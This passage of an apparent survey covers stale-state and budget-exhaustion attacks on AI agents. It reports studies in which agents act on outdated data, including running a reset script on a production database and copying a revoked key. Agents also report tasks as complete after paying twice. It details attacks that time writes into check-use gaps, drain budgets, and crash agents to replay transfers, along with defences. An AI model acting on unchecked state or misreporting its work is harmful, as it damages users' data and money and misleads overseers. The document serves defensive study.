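# Stale-State and Budget-Exhaustion Attacks on AI Agents, and How to Test Servers Against Them

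## How agents use tools, stored results and budgets

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing tool calls, reading the results and choosing again. A tool can be almost anything a program can run, such as a database query, a file edit or a payment. Because the agent acts on real data and somebody pays for each step, it is vulnerable to two kinds of attack that would do little harm to a plain chatbot. Neither requires the attacker to alter the model. In a stale-state attack, the agent acts on a fact that has stopped being true since the agent read it. In a budget-exhaustion attack, the attacker leads the agent to repeat tool calls until it runs out of money, tokens or allowed calls.

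Security researchers call the stale-state flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. A program checks a fact, the fact changes before the program uses it (a period called the check-use gap), and the program acts on the old answer. Programmers encountered this problem in race conditions over files long before agents existed. Budget-exhaustion attacks descend from denial of service. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) credits Kelly and colleagues with formalizing the attack for pay-as-you-go cloud functions as "denial of wallet", in which the attacker makes the victim pay for useless work, whether or not the service stops.

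### One task, step by step

Suppose a company stores its sales data as snapshots and asks an agent to promote one, which means making it the copy that the company's reports use. Each snapshot has a record with a status and a version number that goes up by one with every change. The agent may make at most 20 tool calls. A program called the host runs the agent, keeps its conversation history and sends its calls to a second program, the tool server, which reads or changes the real data and returns a result.

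The work then goes round in a loop:

1. The host sends the model the history so far: the task, descriptions of the available tools, and every earlier call with its result.
2. The model proposes a call, which is a tool's name plus some arguments. Here it asks for the snapshot's record.
3. The host passes the call to the tool server, perhaps after asking a person to approve it.
4. The server does the work and replies. The record stands at version 17, with the status "validated".
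5. The host adds this reply to the history and returns to step 1.

The loop ends when the model answers without proposing a call, or when the host stops it.

Before promoting the snapshot, our agent makes seven more calls to compare row counts, read a release note and look for reports that are still running. The promotion is its ninth call. The history still contains the line "version 17, validated", because a change to the record on the server does not alter text that the host has already stored. If a colleague has re-imported the data in the meantime, the record may be at version 18 and unvalidated. In that case the line in the history is stale state, and the record on the server is the authoritative state. Whether the promotion does harm depends on what the server checks when it receives the call.

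The same task also illustrates a budget-exhaustion attack. The agent has used eight of its 20 calls before the promotion, so twelve remain. A tool server could use up those twelve by repeatedly requesting one more check, and the company would pay for all 20 calls without getting the promotion.

Failed calls also use up the allowance. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that the host's client pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. This is good design, but it means an error message tends to lead to another call. Some hosts rebuild the history for every model call, and others leave it with the model's provider. Zhang and colleagues point out that both arrangements can carry earlier tool results into later inputs, where the provider bills for them again.

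### The Model Context Protocol

Hosts and tool servers need a common message format, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it the industry standard and reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software development kits. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the protocol has wide support. Its 28 July 2026 release came with endorsements from AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

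The host runs a separate client for each server connection. The Model Context Protocol leaves the full conversation history with the host, and one of its design principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. This protects privacy but makes stale state harder for a server to detect. The promotion call gives the server a tool name and some arguments. The server cannot tell that the agent read version 17, or how long ago, unless the call includes that information or the server recorded the read.

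The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made it stateless. Under the previous version, a client connecting over HTTP began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that every later request had to carry. Those requests then had to reach the same running copy of the server, unless all the copies shared a store of sessions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the handshake and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it.

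The protocol's messages are stateless, but the application behind them can still store any amount of state. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, replaced them with handles, which are identifiers that the server creates and the model passes from call to call. In the standard example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns its identifier, which the model supplies when it adds an item. A handle identifies an object but does not freeze it, so a handle for our snapshot could lead to either version 17 or version 18. A handle also does not grant permission, so under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, servers that authenticate their callers should check the caller's authorization against the handle on every call.

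The July version therefore makes little difference to either attack. It removed one hidden store of state, the session, and moved the contents into handles and the history, where the model can at least read them. Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about cost, since stateless messages don't shrink the history that the host keeps and pays for.

### How long a result counts as fresh

MCP does set lifetimes for some cached results, though not for the ones that matter most in our example. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), servers must attach two fields to the completed results of six operations. Four of these return lists (of tools, prompts, resources and resource templates), one returns the server's description of itself, and one reads a resource, which is a piece of data that the server offers under an address. The first field, `ttlMs`, gives a lifetime in milliseconds.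 The client notes when the result arrived and may treat it as fresh while

now < time of receipt + `ttlMs`

so that a value of 300,000 means five minutes. The second field, `cacheScope`, sets whether different users may share the cached copy.

Ordinary tool calls are not among the six, so when the agent calls a tool to look up the snapshot, the protocol attaches no lifetime to the answer. A host that caches the answer has to pick a lifetime itself. The company could instead offer the record as a resource, which would come with a lifetime. But the Model Context Protocol defines this lifetime as a hint, so the server may change the data before the lifetime ends, and the client may keep serving an expired copy if it fails to fetch a new one. A server can also send a change notification, which makes the cached copy stale at once, but only subscribed clients receive it.

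Expiry also applies only to the client's cache. Once the host has copied a result into the conversation, the text stays there until the host removes it, so a record with a five-minute lifetime can remain in the history for hours. The Model Context Protocol leaves context management to each application.

McCaffrey (2026), who designed the lifetimes, noted in *TTL for List Results* that a misconfigured or malicious server could set an excessively long one, but judged the risk minimal because clients may ignore the hint or fetch again if they suspect a change. This seems right for a list of tools, because a call to a tool that no longer exists fails, which gives the client a reason to fetch the list again. It is less convincing for data that decides an action. An outdated "validated" status produces no error, so nothing prompts the client to suspect a change. According to Model Context Protocol's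 *Caching hints*, the official Python kit defaults to the safer setting, a lifetime of zero for every result, so a server's author has to choose a long lifetime.

### Copies that outlast the facts

Saved checkpoints can hold stale state, as can the history and the caches. A checkpoint is a stored copy of an agent's working state that the host can use to resume after a crash or undo a mistake. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes DeltaBox, a system that cut the time to save and restore checkpoints to a few milliseconds by storing only what had changed. However fast it is, a rollback restores only what the checkpoint covers. If the host takes our agent back to the moment after its first call, the history again ends with "version 17, validated", but the company's server is not rolled back.

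Approvals go stale as well. Suppose a manager approves the promotion while the screen shows version 17. If the host records only "promotion approved", the approval also covers version 18. Rashidi discusses a related failure called lingering authority, where a permission for one subtask stays valid after the subtask has closed. PORTICO, a system in the survey, counters this with time-limited permission tokens that it withdraws as soon as the subtask is complete. It would not catch the manager's case, because the data changes while the subtask is still open.

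In the July version of MCP, a server that needs an answer from the user in the middle of a call returns its question with a packet that holds a copy of its working state. The client then repeats the call with the answer and the packet attached. In the notes for the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) illustrated this with a server that asks whether to delete three files. The packet decodes to a step number and the three file names. If the user answers an hour later, the packet will still hold the same three names, even if the files' contents have changed.

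These cases have much in common, but researchers have mostly studied them separately. In a survey, Rashidi counted two papers on TOCTOU in agents and four on threats specific to MCP, and argues that both groups are working on the same problem, validating state, without a shared vocabulary for it. Rashidi was the survey's only author and put each paper in exactly one category, so the counts depend on how he sorted them.

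### What a task can use up

A budget is a limit on the calls, tokens, money, time or storage that a task may use. Our 20-call limit is the simplest kind because it needs only a counter. It is also crude, because a one-line reply and a fifty-page reply each count as one call. Counting tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure text, captures that difference. The cost in money depends on the number of tokens, but also on the provider's prices and the mix of input and output tokens. Zhang and colleagues calculate a session's cost by adding up input tokens at one price and output tokens at another for every model call. Tools may also charge their own fees.

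Time limits can apply to a single call or to the whole task. Storage is easy to overlook because it fills with the checkpoints, logs and abandoned baskets that calls leave behind. The Model Context Protocol suggests that the server state a handle's retention period in the tool's description, for example 24 hours of inactivity, so that the model can consider it before creating anything.

Limiting one resource does not reliably limit another. An agent can stay within 20 calls and still run up a large bill if the replies are long. The security rules in the Model Context Protocol's tools specification require servers to limit the rate of calls and recommend that clients set timeouts, but they include no limit on tokens or money. Even with that rate limit, a loop that makes one call a minute can run all day. A tool server can count the calls that reach it, but the model provider bills whoever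 runs the host, so no single party sees all the usage.

### Who can mount which attack

An attacker who can change shared data does not need to contact the agent. In the example, the attacker could be a colleague, a supplier or another agent with write access to the snapshot. To carry out a stale-state attack, they only need to write to it after the agent reads the record and before the promotion. They can also attack the budget if the agent reads text they control. *From Shield to Target*, cited by Zhang and colleagues, linked payloads in documents, shared memory and other channels to higher token use and longer delays. Repeated writes may have a similar effect by forcing the agent to keep rereading the record.

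An attacker who controls a tool server, or its replies, can carry out both attacks directly. The server can present an old record as current, mark a result as valid for too long or withhold change notifications. It can also pad its replies and ask for further calls. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls only the content returned by a remote tool that the victim's agent already has permission to call. The attacker needs no stolen credentials or access to the victim's files. A check inside a hostile server can't protect against the person who runs it, so protection has to come from the host or from a separate system that owns the data.

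The caller steers the agent through its ordinary input, as a customer does when writing to a support agent that a company pays for. The caller can exhaust a budget by asking for work that takes many calls or very long answers. ThinkTrap, another study that Zhang and colleagues cite, drew long outputs from commercial models with no inside access. Stale state is harder for a caller to arrange, since they may have no right to change the record, but they do have some control over timing. They can start two tasks on the same record at once, leave a confirmation unanswered until the facts have changed, or reuse an old handle.

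These failures also happen by accident. A nightly job may re-import the data while the agent is reading release notes. If a connection drops halfway through a reply, the July version of MCP requires the client to resend the request under a new identifier, as Model Context Protocol records, even though the server may already have done the work. A vague error message from an honest server can keep an agent retrying until it has used all 20 calls. If the agent promotes an unvalidated version 18, the company's reports are wrong whether a rival or the nightly job wrote that version. A check that looks for signs of an attacker will therefore miss many of the failures it should stop.

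## How an agent comes to act on outdated state

In the classic form of the check-use gap, a Unix program with high privileges opens a file for an ordinary user. It first checks with the operating system whether the user may read the file at a given path and, if so, opens that path. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaw to the path, which is a name rather than a fixed reference to one file. After the check but before the program opens the file, an attacker who can write to the directory replaces the file with a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another file. The program then opens that other file with its own privileges.

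Systems programmers have two main remedies, neither of which depends on the program being fast. A program can open the file first and run its checks on the open file, so renaming things in the directory no longer matters. Or it can use an atomic system call, which checks and acts in one indivisible step.

### From file names to tool calls

An agent that reads a record with one tool call and acts on it with another has the same flaw, but with a much longer gap. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) locates the gap between successive calls, when nothing prevents the data from changing. The gap is longer because an agent's host has to wait for the model to choose the next call, while a conventional program moves to its next call almost at once.

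That wait usually lasts seconds. Lilienthal and Hong measured an average of 1.70 seconds between dependent calls in a simulated Slack workspace, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agents that operate a screen take longer. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of the time between observing a screen and acting on it, which was 6.51 seconds on average on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and between 4.18 and 15.43 seconds on Android. These figures cover a single step, but our snapshot agent read the record in its first call and promoted it in its ninth. At 6.51 seconds a step, that gap would be about 52 seconds, not counting the time the tools take or any wait for a manager's approval.

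A long gap does no harm if nothing relevant changes. Su and colleagues define a stale action in a way that takes this into account. Let v(a, s) be 1 if action a is valid in state s, and 0 if it is not. An action that the agent chose from observation o and carries out at time t, when the state is s(t), is stale if

v(a, o) = 1 and v(a, s(t)) = 0

The definition covers actions that were right when the agent chose them but became wrong because of a later change. It excludes actions that were mistaken from the start and actions that stay valid despite a change. As an example of the second exclusion, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, describe an audit update that raises a snapshot's version number but leaves the snapshot eligible for promotion.

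### Where the outdated fact comes from

In the simplest case, someone else changes the data after the agent has read it, as when the colleague re-imports the sales data while our agent is reading release notes. The agent can also receive an old value to begin with, if the server answers from a replica (a copy of the database) that has not yet received the latest write.

Caches have the same effect, and they can hold an old value for much longer. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the web-fetching tools that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to developers. They put up pages containing unguessable codes, asked each service about a page, changed the page and asked again, while watching their server's log. OpenAI's tool kept using its stored copy for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more. All three shared copies between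 customers, so one customer could get a page fetched hours earlier for another. Websites can send a Cache-Control header to limit how long others may reuse a page, but the tools largely ignored it. The main exception was Anthropic's tool, which in mid-October 2026 began to respect the strictest setting, "no-store", on the test pages.

For about three days, Chen and colleagues also asked the services every 45 minutes for public values that only rise, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain, so each answer showed how old the copy was. OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven, while Google's were almost always current.

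Rereading a stale fact through the same cache returns the same old value, which looks like confirmation. Downloading the page again does not always help either. Chen and colleagues found that about 60% of follow-up answers from OpenAI's tool were still out of date after it had fetched an updated page. They tested answers to questions about web pages, not actions or business records, but an agent that checks a supplier's price with such a tool before placing an order would still have this problem.

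On a web page, the target of an action can change as well as the facts behind it. The agent picks a button from a screenshot or the page's code while the page is still loading. In an example Jiang and colleagues take from the Forbes home page, an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area where the agent means to click, so the click can open the advertiser's page.

Permissions can also change during a task. An agent may learn that it can edit a folder, and an administrator may revoke that permission before the agent makes the edit. The server will refuse the edit if it checks permission on every call, but the edit may go through if some component relies on the stored result of the earlier check. Rashidi identifies relying indefinitely on a single check as a root cause of several kinds of flaw, including those involving stale web pages and MCP tools that a client validates only when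 it first discovers them.

Chen and colleagues observed a mild case in Anthropic's fetcher. It reads a site's robots.txt, the file that sets out which pages automated visitors may read, and reuses those rules for later fetches. A site that withdrew permission could therefore still receive some requests under the old rules, although the fetcher had requested the file within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. Rashidi also cites a patched flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the use could come before the check. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project.

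### TOCTOU-Bench, the first study of agents

Lilienthal and Hong published the first dedicated study of the gap in agents in August 2025. Its GPT-4o results are dated, but its tasks and defences are still instructive. They built their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from AgentDojo, an existing suite of 97 simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. They removed the tasks designed for prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the agent reads) and those with fewer than two tool calls, since the flaw needs a check and a later use. They went through the correct sequence of calls for each of the remaining 66 tasks by hand, and labelled 56 vulnerable because an early call read something that a later call assumed to be unchanged.

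So the pattern is common in everyday office work. The labels mark opportunities for harm and don't show how often harm occurs, since Lilienthal and Hong did not change the data in the middle of a task to see what the agent would do.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences. One was prompt rewriting, in which a model rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. They suggest that the requests were too explicit to leave much room for a different plan.

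For automatic detection, GPT-4o examined every ordered pair of tools in an environment and labelled those that could form a vulnerable check and use. A monitor then watched for those pairs while the agent worked, and could stop the call and alert the user. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans. The monitor relied only on tool descriptions, whereas the hand labels also took account of the request and the plan. For example, reading an inbox and then sending a message is risky only if the message depends on what the inbox contained, which can't be determined from the tool descriptions.

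The third defence combines a vulnerable pair of calls into one tool, so that both run without returning to the model in between. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% seems inconsistent with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, so the two figures presumably measure different things.

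### Why a shorter gap is not a closed one

A fused tool still makes two calls, one after the other, and 0.07 seconds is ample time for a database to accept another write. Suppose other people change a record at random, once a minute on average. The chance that at least one change lands in a gap of g seconds is

1 − e^(−g/60)

which is 2.8% for a gap of 1.70 seconds and 0.12% for 0.07 seconds. Over 10,000 tasks, about 280 collisions become about 12. A company might accept that if the collisions are accidental and the mistakes are cheap.

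An attacker who runs the tool server, or can read its log, can see the first call arrive and time a write to follow it. An attacker who can't see the call can write repeatedly until one write lands in the gap between the check and the change. To close the gap, the system that owns the data has to make the check and the change in one step, or refuse the change if the facts that were checked no longer hold.

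Fusing also prevents the model from using its judgement between the calls, which is fine when the second call follows mechanically from the first. But our snapshot agent has to compare row counts and read a release note after it sees the record, so no fused pair can cover its whole gap.

### Pages that change before the click

In a March 2026 study, Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when a website changes during an agent's task. The attacker controls a website that the agent visits and can time changes to its pages, but cannot tamper with the agent, its model or its prompt. They built nine test pages and added five cases on live sites, including eBay, Yahoo Finance and Google Sheets. In some cases the interface changes, as when a subscription pop-up covers the link the agent wants. In others the data changes, as when a ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 after the user has set a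 limit of $600. The rest involve something that expires, such as a one-time password.

All ten open-source agents tested failed at least nine of the 14 cases, and seven failed every case. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) avoided the five interface cases because they select an element through the page's code instead of clicking at a position on the screen. If the element moves, the click still reaches it, and if it disappears, the click usually fails. Selecting elements this way didn't protect the agents against a changed price, because the "buy" button stayed the same.

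The totals make some of these failures look more serious than they are. An agent fails the Yahoo Finance case if the share price changes after the agent reads it but before the agent reports it, which is hard to avoid when the price updates every few seconds. A password entered too late causes a rejected login, not a wrong purchase, although an agent that keeps retrying can use up its budget.

Jiang and colleagues propose a defence called pre-execution validation. As soon as the agent observes a page, a validator starts recording changes to the page's structure, text and layout. If it has recorded any changes by the time the agent is about to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

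A sample agent from OpenAI had failed all 14 cases, and a warning in its system prompt had made no difference. After the check was added, the attack did not succeed in any of the ten runs of each case. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while a model typically spends 5 to 15 seconds reasoning.

The defence leaves about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click. To estimate the risk, Jiang and colleagues assume that planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds. If the remaining gap w is shorter than b − a, an attacker who picks the best moment for a change succeeds with probability

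w / (b − a)

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, that comes to 2.6%. In practice the attacks succeeded less often, in two of 1,000 trials when the change came at a fixed moment and in three when it came at a random moment.

Jiang and colleagues consider this too rare to exploit, which is reasonable for a single visit but less so for a busy website. At 0.2% per visit, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after about 350 visits. The formula also depends on how much the planning time varies, not its length, so an agent with more regular timing would be easier to hit.

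False alarms are another drawback. Advertisements and other widgets refresh all the time, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can cause needless pauses. The attack success rate doesn't measure false alarms, because a validator that cancelled every action would also reduce that rate to zero.

Su and colleagues try to be more selective with NightWatch, a system in which a small model watches the screen while the main agent reasons. NightWatch interrupts the reasoning if a dialog, an error or a new page appears, and discards a planned action if its target has gone or is covered. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, this raised the larger agent's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%.

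Both systems monitor only what the browser displays. If a shop changes a price in its database and the open page does not refresh, neither system can detect the change, and only the shop's server can reject an order at the old price.

### Whether current agents notice a silent change

Newer models do not reliably avoid the problem. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated workplace in which a record changes after the agent has seen it. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment that has to fit a person's mail and calendar. The clinic's system shows a session's location, then changes it without notice once the agent starts booking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 bookings correctly. With a reminder to verify the session and a link to its record, it completed two correctly, and it followed the link in only one of the 16 runs. When the confirmation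 page showed the new location, it completed 15.

In another task, the agent approves an insurance claim, for which the right amount is

min(claimed amount − deductible, current limit)

The policy limit changes after the agent reads it. On a claim of $1,000 with a $100 deductible, for example, cutting the limit from $950 to $700 lowers the right answer from $900 to $700. Opus 5 looked up the policy again in all ten runs and got every amount right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right without help, and nine when the system showed it the current policy before approval. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got none right without help and five with it. Opus 5 may have had a hint, because the insurance instructions refer to the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions contain nothing similar.

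The samples are small, and the improvement for Sonnet 5 is no longer statistically significant after correcting for all the tests in the paper. The clinic experiment also lacked a matched unaided run in which nothing changed, so the 0 out of 16 does not measure how much of the failure the change caused. The 15 successes do show that Opus 5 could do the task when it had the current value.

*When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed* (Rapoport, 2026) reports similar failures in Claude Code. Rapoport ran the tests for Backslash Security, which sells protection for AI agents and so has an interest in finding such failures. In each run, the agent read a configuration file, an ordinary event such as an edit or a branch switch changed a value in it, and the agent then received a second request that depended on that value. No one was present to approve its actions. Rapoport ran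 each scenario 12 times on each of two models and judged the resulting files, not the agent's account of them. In control runs without the change, neither model ever wrote a wrong value.

| What changed after the agent read it | Harmful result | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login requirement switched on | Production settings with login switched off | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Secret key replaced after a leak | Old key copied into a deployment script | No key written | 12 of 12 |
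| Database moved to a new host | Old host written into the code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Configuration switched from test to production | Reset script run on the production database | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

In the database reset, the agent had read that the script would clear the development database. The user then switched to another branch of the code, where the same file pointed to the production database, and asked for a routine clean-up. Sonnet 5 destroyed the production data (a text file standing in for a database) in ten runs. Opus 5 ran the script in five of its twelve runs and restored the file from version control each time, which would not work for a real production database. In the other seven, it reread the configuration and stopped.

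Claude Code has a check that stops the agent from overwriting a file that has changed since the agent read it. The check did not apply to the login setting or the secret key, because the agent read each value from one file and wrote it into another. Sonnet 5 avoided copying the old key in all 12 runs. In eight it wrote a script that reads the key at run time, and in the other four it wrote no script and asked first.

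Rapoport chose the scenarios and reports that the rates varied between batches, so the rates do not show how often agents act on outdated state in normal use. But neither model was safer in every case. Opus 5 caught the new database host in 11 of 12 runs but copied the retired key every time. A server's owner therefore cannot rely on the calling agent to have rechecked the state, even if the agent runs on a stronger model.

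Many of these failures seem to happen because the agent doesn't check whether its information is still current. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models with web search on public figures who had recently died or left office. When asked whether a person was still alive, nearly all the configurations set to high reasoning effort answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. When the models were asked for people to invite to a jury or a similar event, median accuracy fell by 27.5 points because they recommended people who had died. The outdated facts came from the models' training rather than an earlier tool call, but the models likewise didn't check them.

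*LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark of geographic tasks in a changing world, found that agents make most of their queries at the start and rarely check again. Agents observed every change that mattered in only 14.1% and 11.8% of runs in its two settings. They also sometimes reported the relevant changes correctly but still made the wrong decision, at rates of 36.4% and 38.6%.

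## Actions and permissions that are used twice

An agent can also have outdated information about its own actions. If our snapshot agent promotes version 17 twice in a row, the second promotion changes nothing. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Making a payment, sending an email and opening a support ticket are not idempotent, so an agent that mistakes a completed payment for a failed one may pay again.

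### A payment that seems to have failed

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for $500.

1. The agent calls the payment tool, and the host sends the request to the server.
2. The server makes the payment and records it.
3. The connection drops before the server's reply reaches the host.
4. The host stops waiting and adds a timeout error to the history.
5. The model reads the error and proposes the same call again.
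6. The server makes a second payment and confirms it.

The history now shows one failed payment and one successful one, as it would if the first request had never arrived. It does not show that the supplier has received $1,000. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email, and compared the agents' reports with a hidden record of what had happened. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

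A timeout can mean that the server never carried out the request, carried it out but the reply got lost, or is still working on it. The agent receives the same error in all three cases. Client libraries commonly retry failed requests automatically, so the model doesn't always choose what happens next. When Li added such retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

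### Checking before trying again

The obvious remedy is to find out what happened before retrying. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built this check into a wrapper around the agent's tools. They designed it for four kinds of failure:

- **Timeout after dispatch:** the server has received the request and may have finished it, but the reply doesn't arrive in time.
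- **Delayed visibility:** the action has worked, but a read still returns the old state.
- **Partial success:** the server completes only part of the action, and may report success anyway.
- **Stale conflict:** the action fails because another process has changed the record since the agent read it.

If a call clearly succeeds or fails, the wrapper passes on the answer. If the outcome is unclear, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a verifier, a read-only check that a developer has written for that action. If the verifier returns "true", the wrapper reports success, and if it returns "false", the wrapper sends the call again. If it returns "unknown", the wrapper waits and checks again, provided it has attempts left. The verifier has to test the whole intended result, because an invoice record can exist and still lack its amount.

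Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in 300 simulated runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task the agent had to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message, and in the other it had to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the simulator injected timeouts with 35% probability and delayed reads with 25% probability. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent duplicated an action.

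| Fault level | Customer task, no wrapper | Customer task, wrapper | Invoice task, no wrapper | Invoice task, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the unwrapped agent's prompt included an instruction to retry without checking. Each percentage comes from 25 runs, and the drop was statistically significant in four of the six pairs. On the customer task at the high fault level, the wrapped agent had a 100% task success rate but duplicated an action in a fifth of the runs, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the duplicates.

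In a separate test on the customer task, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared the full wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. The check-only version duplicated actions in about 20% of runs, against 28% for the full wrapper, and completed about 80% of tasks, against 72%. The benefit therefore seems to come from the check, while each retry creates another chance of a duplicate. If the outcome is still unknown when the attempts run out, the published algorithm returns "failure". The agent is then back at step 4 of our example, with an error for a payment that may have gone through.

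Even without a wrapper, stronger models check whether an action succeeded, at least when their instructions stress that each action must happen exactly once. With such instructions, the six strongest models in Li's tests usually read the record back before retrying, and they duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs in which the server completed the action but its reply was lost.

The same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the original request was still in progress. Rates ranged from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 72% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The agent looked for the payment, found none because the server had not made it yet, and sent the request again, so both requests went through.

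Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out. Suppose a request times out at time t₀, and an agent always completes the task within a further time T if the request was lost. To do so, it must resend by t₀ + T. Now suppose that the request was only slow and takes effect at t₀ + δ, and that reads lag behind the true state by λ. If

δ > T + λ

then everything the agent reads before resending is the same as if the request had been lost. It resends, and the action happens twice.

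Waiting solves the problem only if the server guarantees a maximum processing time Δ. The agent can then wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and trust what it reads. When every delay was 90 seconds, a wrapper configured with an assumed maximum of 120 seconds achieved exactly-once results in 99% of runs. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, 16% of runs still had duplicates even with an assumed maximum of one hour, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

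### Idempotency keys

The server can recognise the retry using an idempotency key, so the agent doesn't have to work out what happened. The client creates this identifier once for each intended action and sends it with every attempt. The server stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without repeating the action. Li adopted the convention of the payment company Stripe, under which the server also rejects a known key that arrives with different parameters. A slow original and its retry carry the same key, so only the first to arrive takes effect.

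When Li let every write accept a key and changed nothing else, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Keys also help when the network delivers a single request twice. The agent then sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check, so the first attempt must include the key.

An idempotency key works only if the server supports it. In *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from failures, agents that sent keys recovered in 33.20% of eligible trials when many servers did not support the keys. When the servers in all 12 test workflows supported them, agents recovered in 97.24% of eligible trials and produced no duplicates. The Model Context Protocol's request identifier can't replace a key because it changes when the client resends an interrupted request.

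Suppressing duplicates also leaves open whether the action happened at all. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's runtime at chosen moments while it replayed saved model outputs against a simulated server. In 100 trials, the crash came after the server had acted but before the runtime had recorded the action. When the runtime did not query the server afterwards, no action ran twice, but the runtime could not determine the outcome in any of these trials. With that query and the runtime's other safeguards, recovery succeeded in all 300 trials that tested it. The safeguards reduced the runtime's throughput to about a seventh of the simplest version's.

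With agents, it is also less clear who should create the key. In conventional software, a programmer writes code that creates a key and saves it before sending the request. *Agent Mesh* (2026) points out that an agent generates its operations as it runs, so a developer may have no place in the code to attach a key. The model often has to supply the key itself, as an extra argument.

This usually works for an ordinary retry because the first key is still in the history. In Li's tests of slow requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, none of which caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries led to a duplicate. In two retries, the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused a duplicate.

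### Restoring an agent from a checkpoint

If the host restores the agent from a checkpoint, the old key disappears from the history. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent.

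The host automatically restores the agent to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The history now contains the user's request but no payment, so the agent sends $500 again and makes up another reference number. The bank checks for repeated references, finds none and accepts the transfer. Both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records. Bob now has $1,000 and can crash the agent again to get more.

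The agent unintentionally disables the bank's duplicate detection, which relies on the caller sending an identical request when it retries. Conventional programs can do that, but a language model writes the request from scratch each time. Zheng and colleagues note that the model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding differences in the graphics processors that run it.

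In a test on Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a second transfer, while ten runs without a restore produced none. The experiment was small, used only one model, and placed the checkpoint where it would do the most harm. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being weak. A more capable model would also lack the deleted history, and wouldn't know about the first transfer unless it requested a list of recent transfers from the bank.

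Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related problems with all of them. LangGraph users reported tools running again when a task resumed, CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding a session cannot undo effects outside it. According to the survey, none of the frameworks guarantees that a tool's action happens exactly once. The number of reports per framework ranged from one to more than eight, partly because some products have more users. Some reports have little to do with checkpoints, such as the complaint that Cursor's undo function reverts the work of other agents.

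The proposed defence, ACRFence, is a proxy between the host and the tool server that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It disregards fields that normally change, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and compares those that express the purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, the proxy returns the recorded reply and sends nothing to the server.
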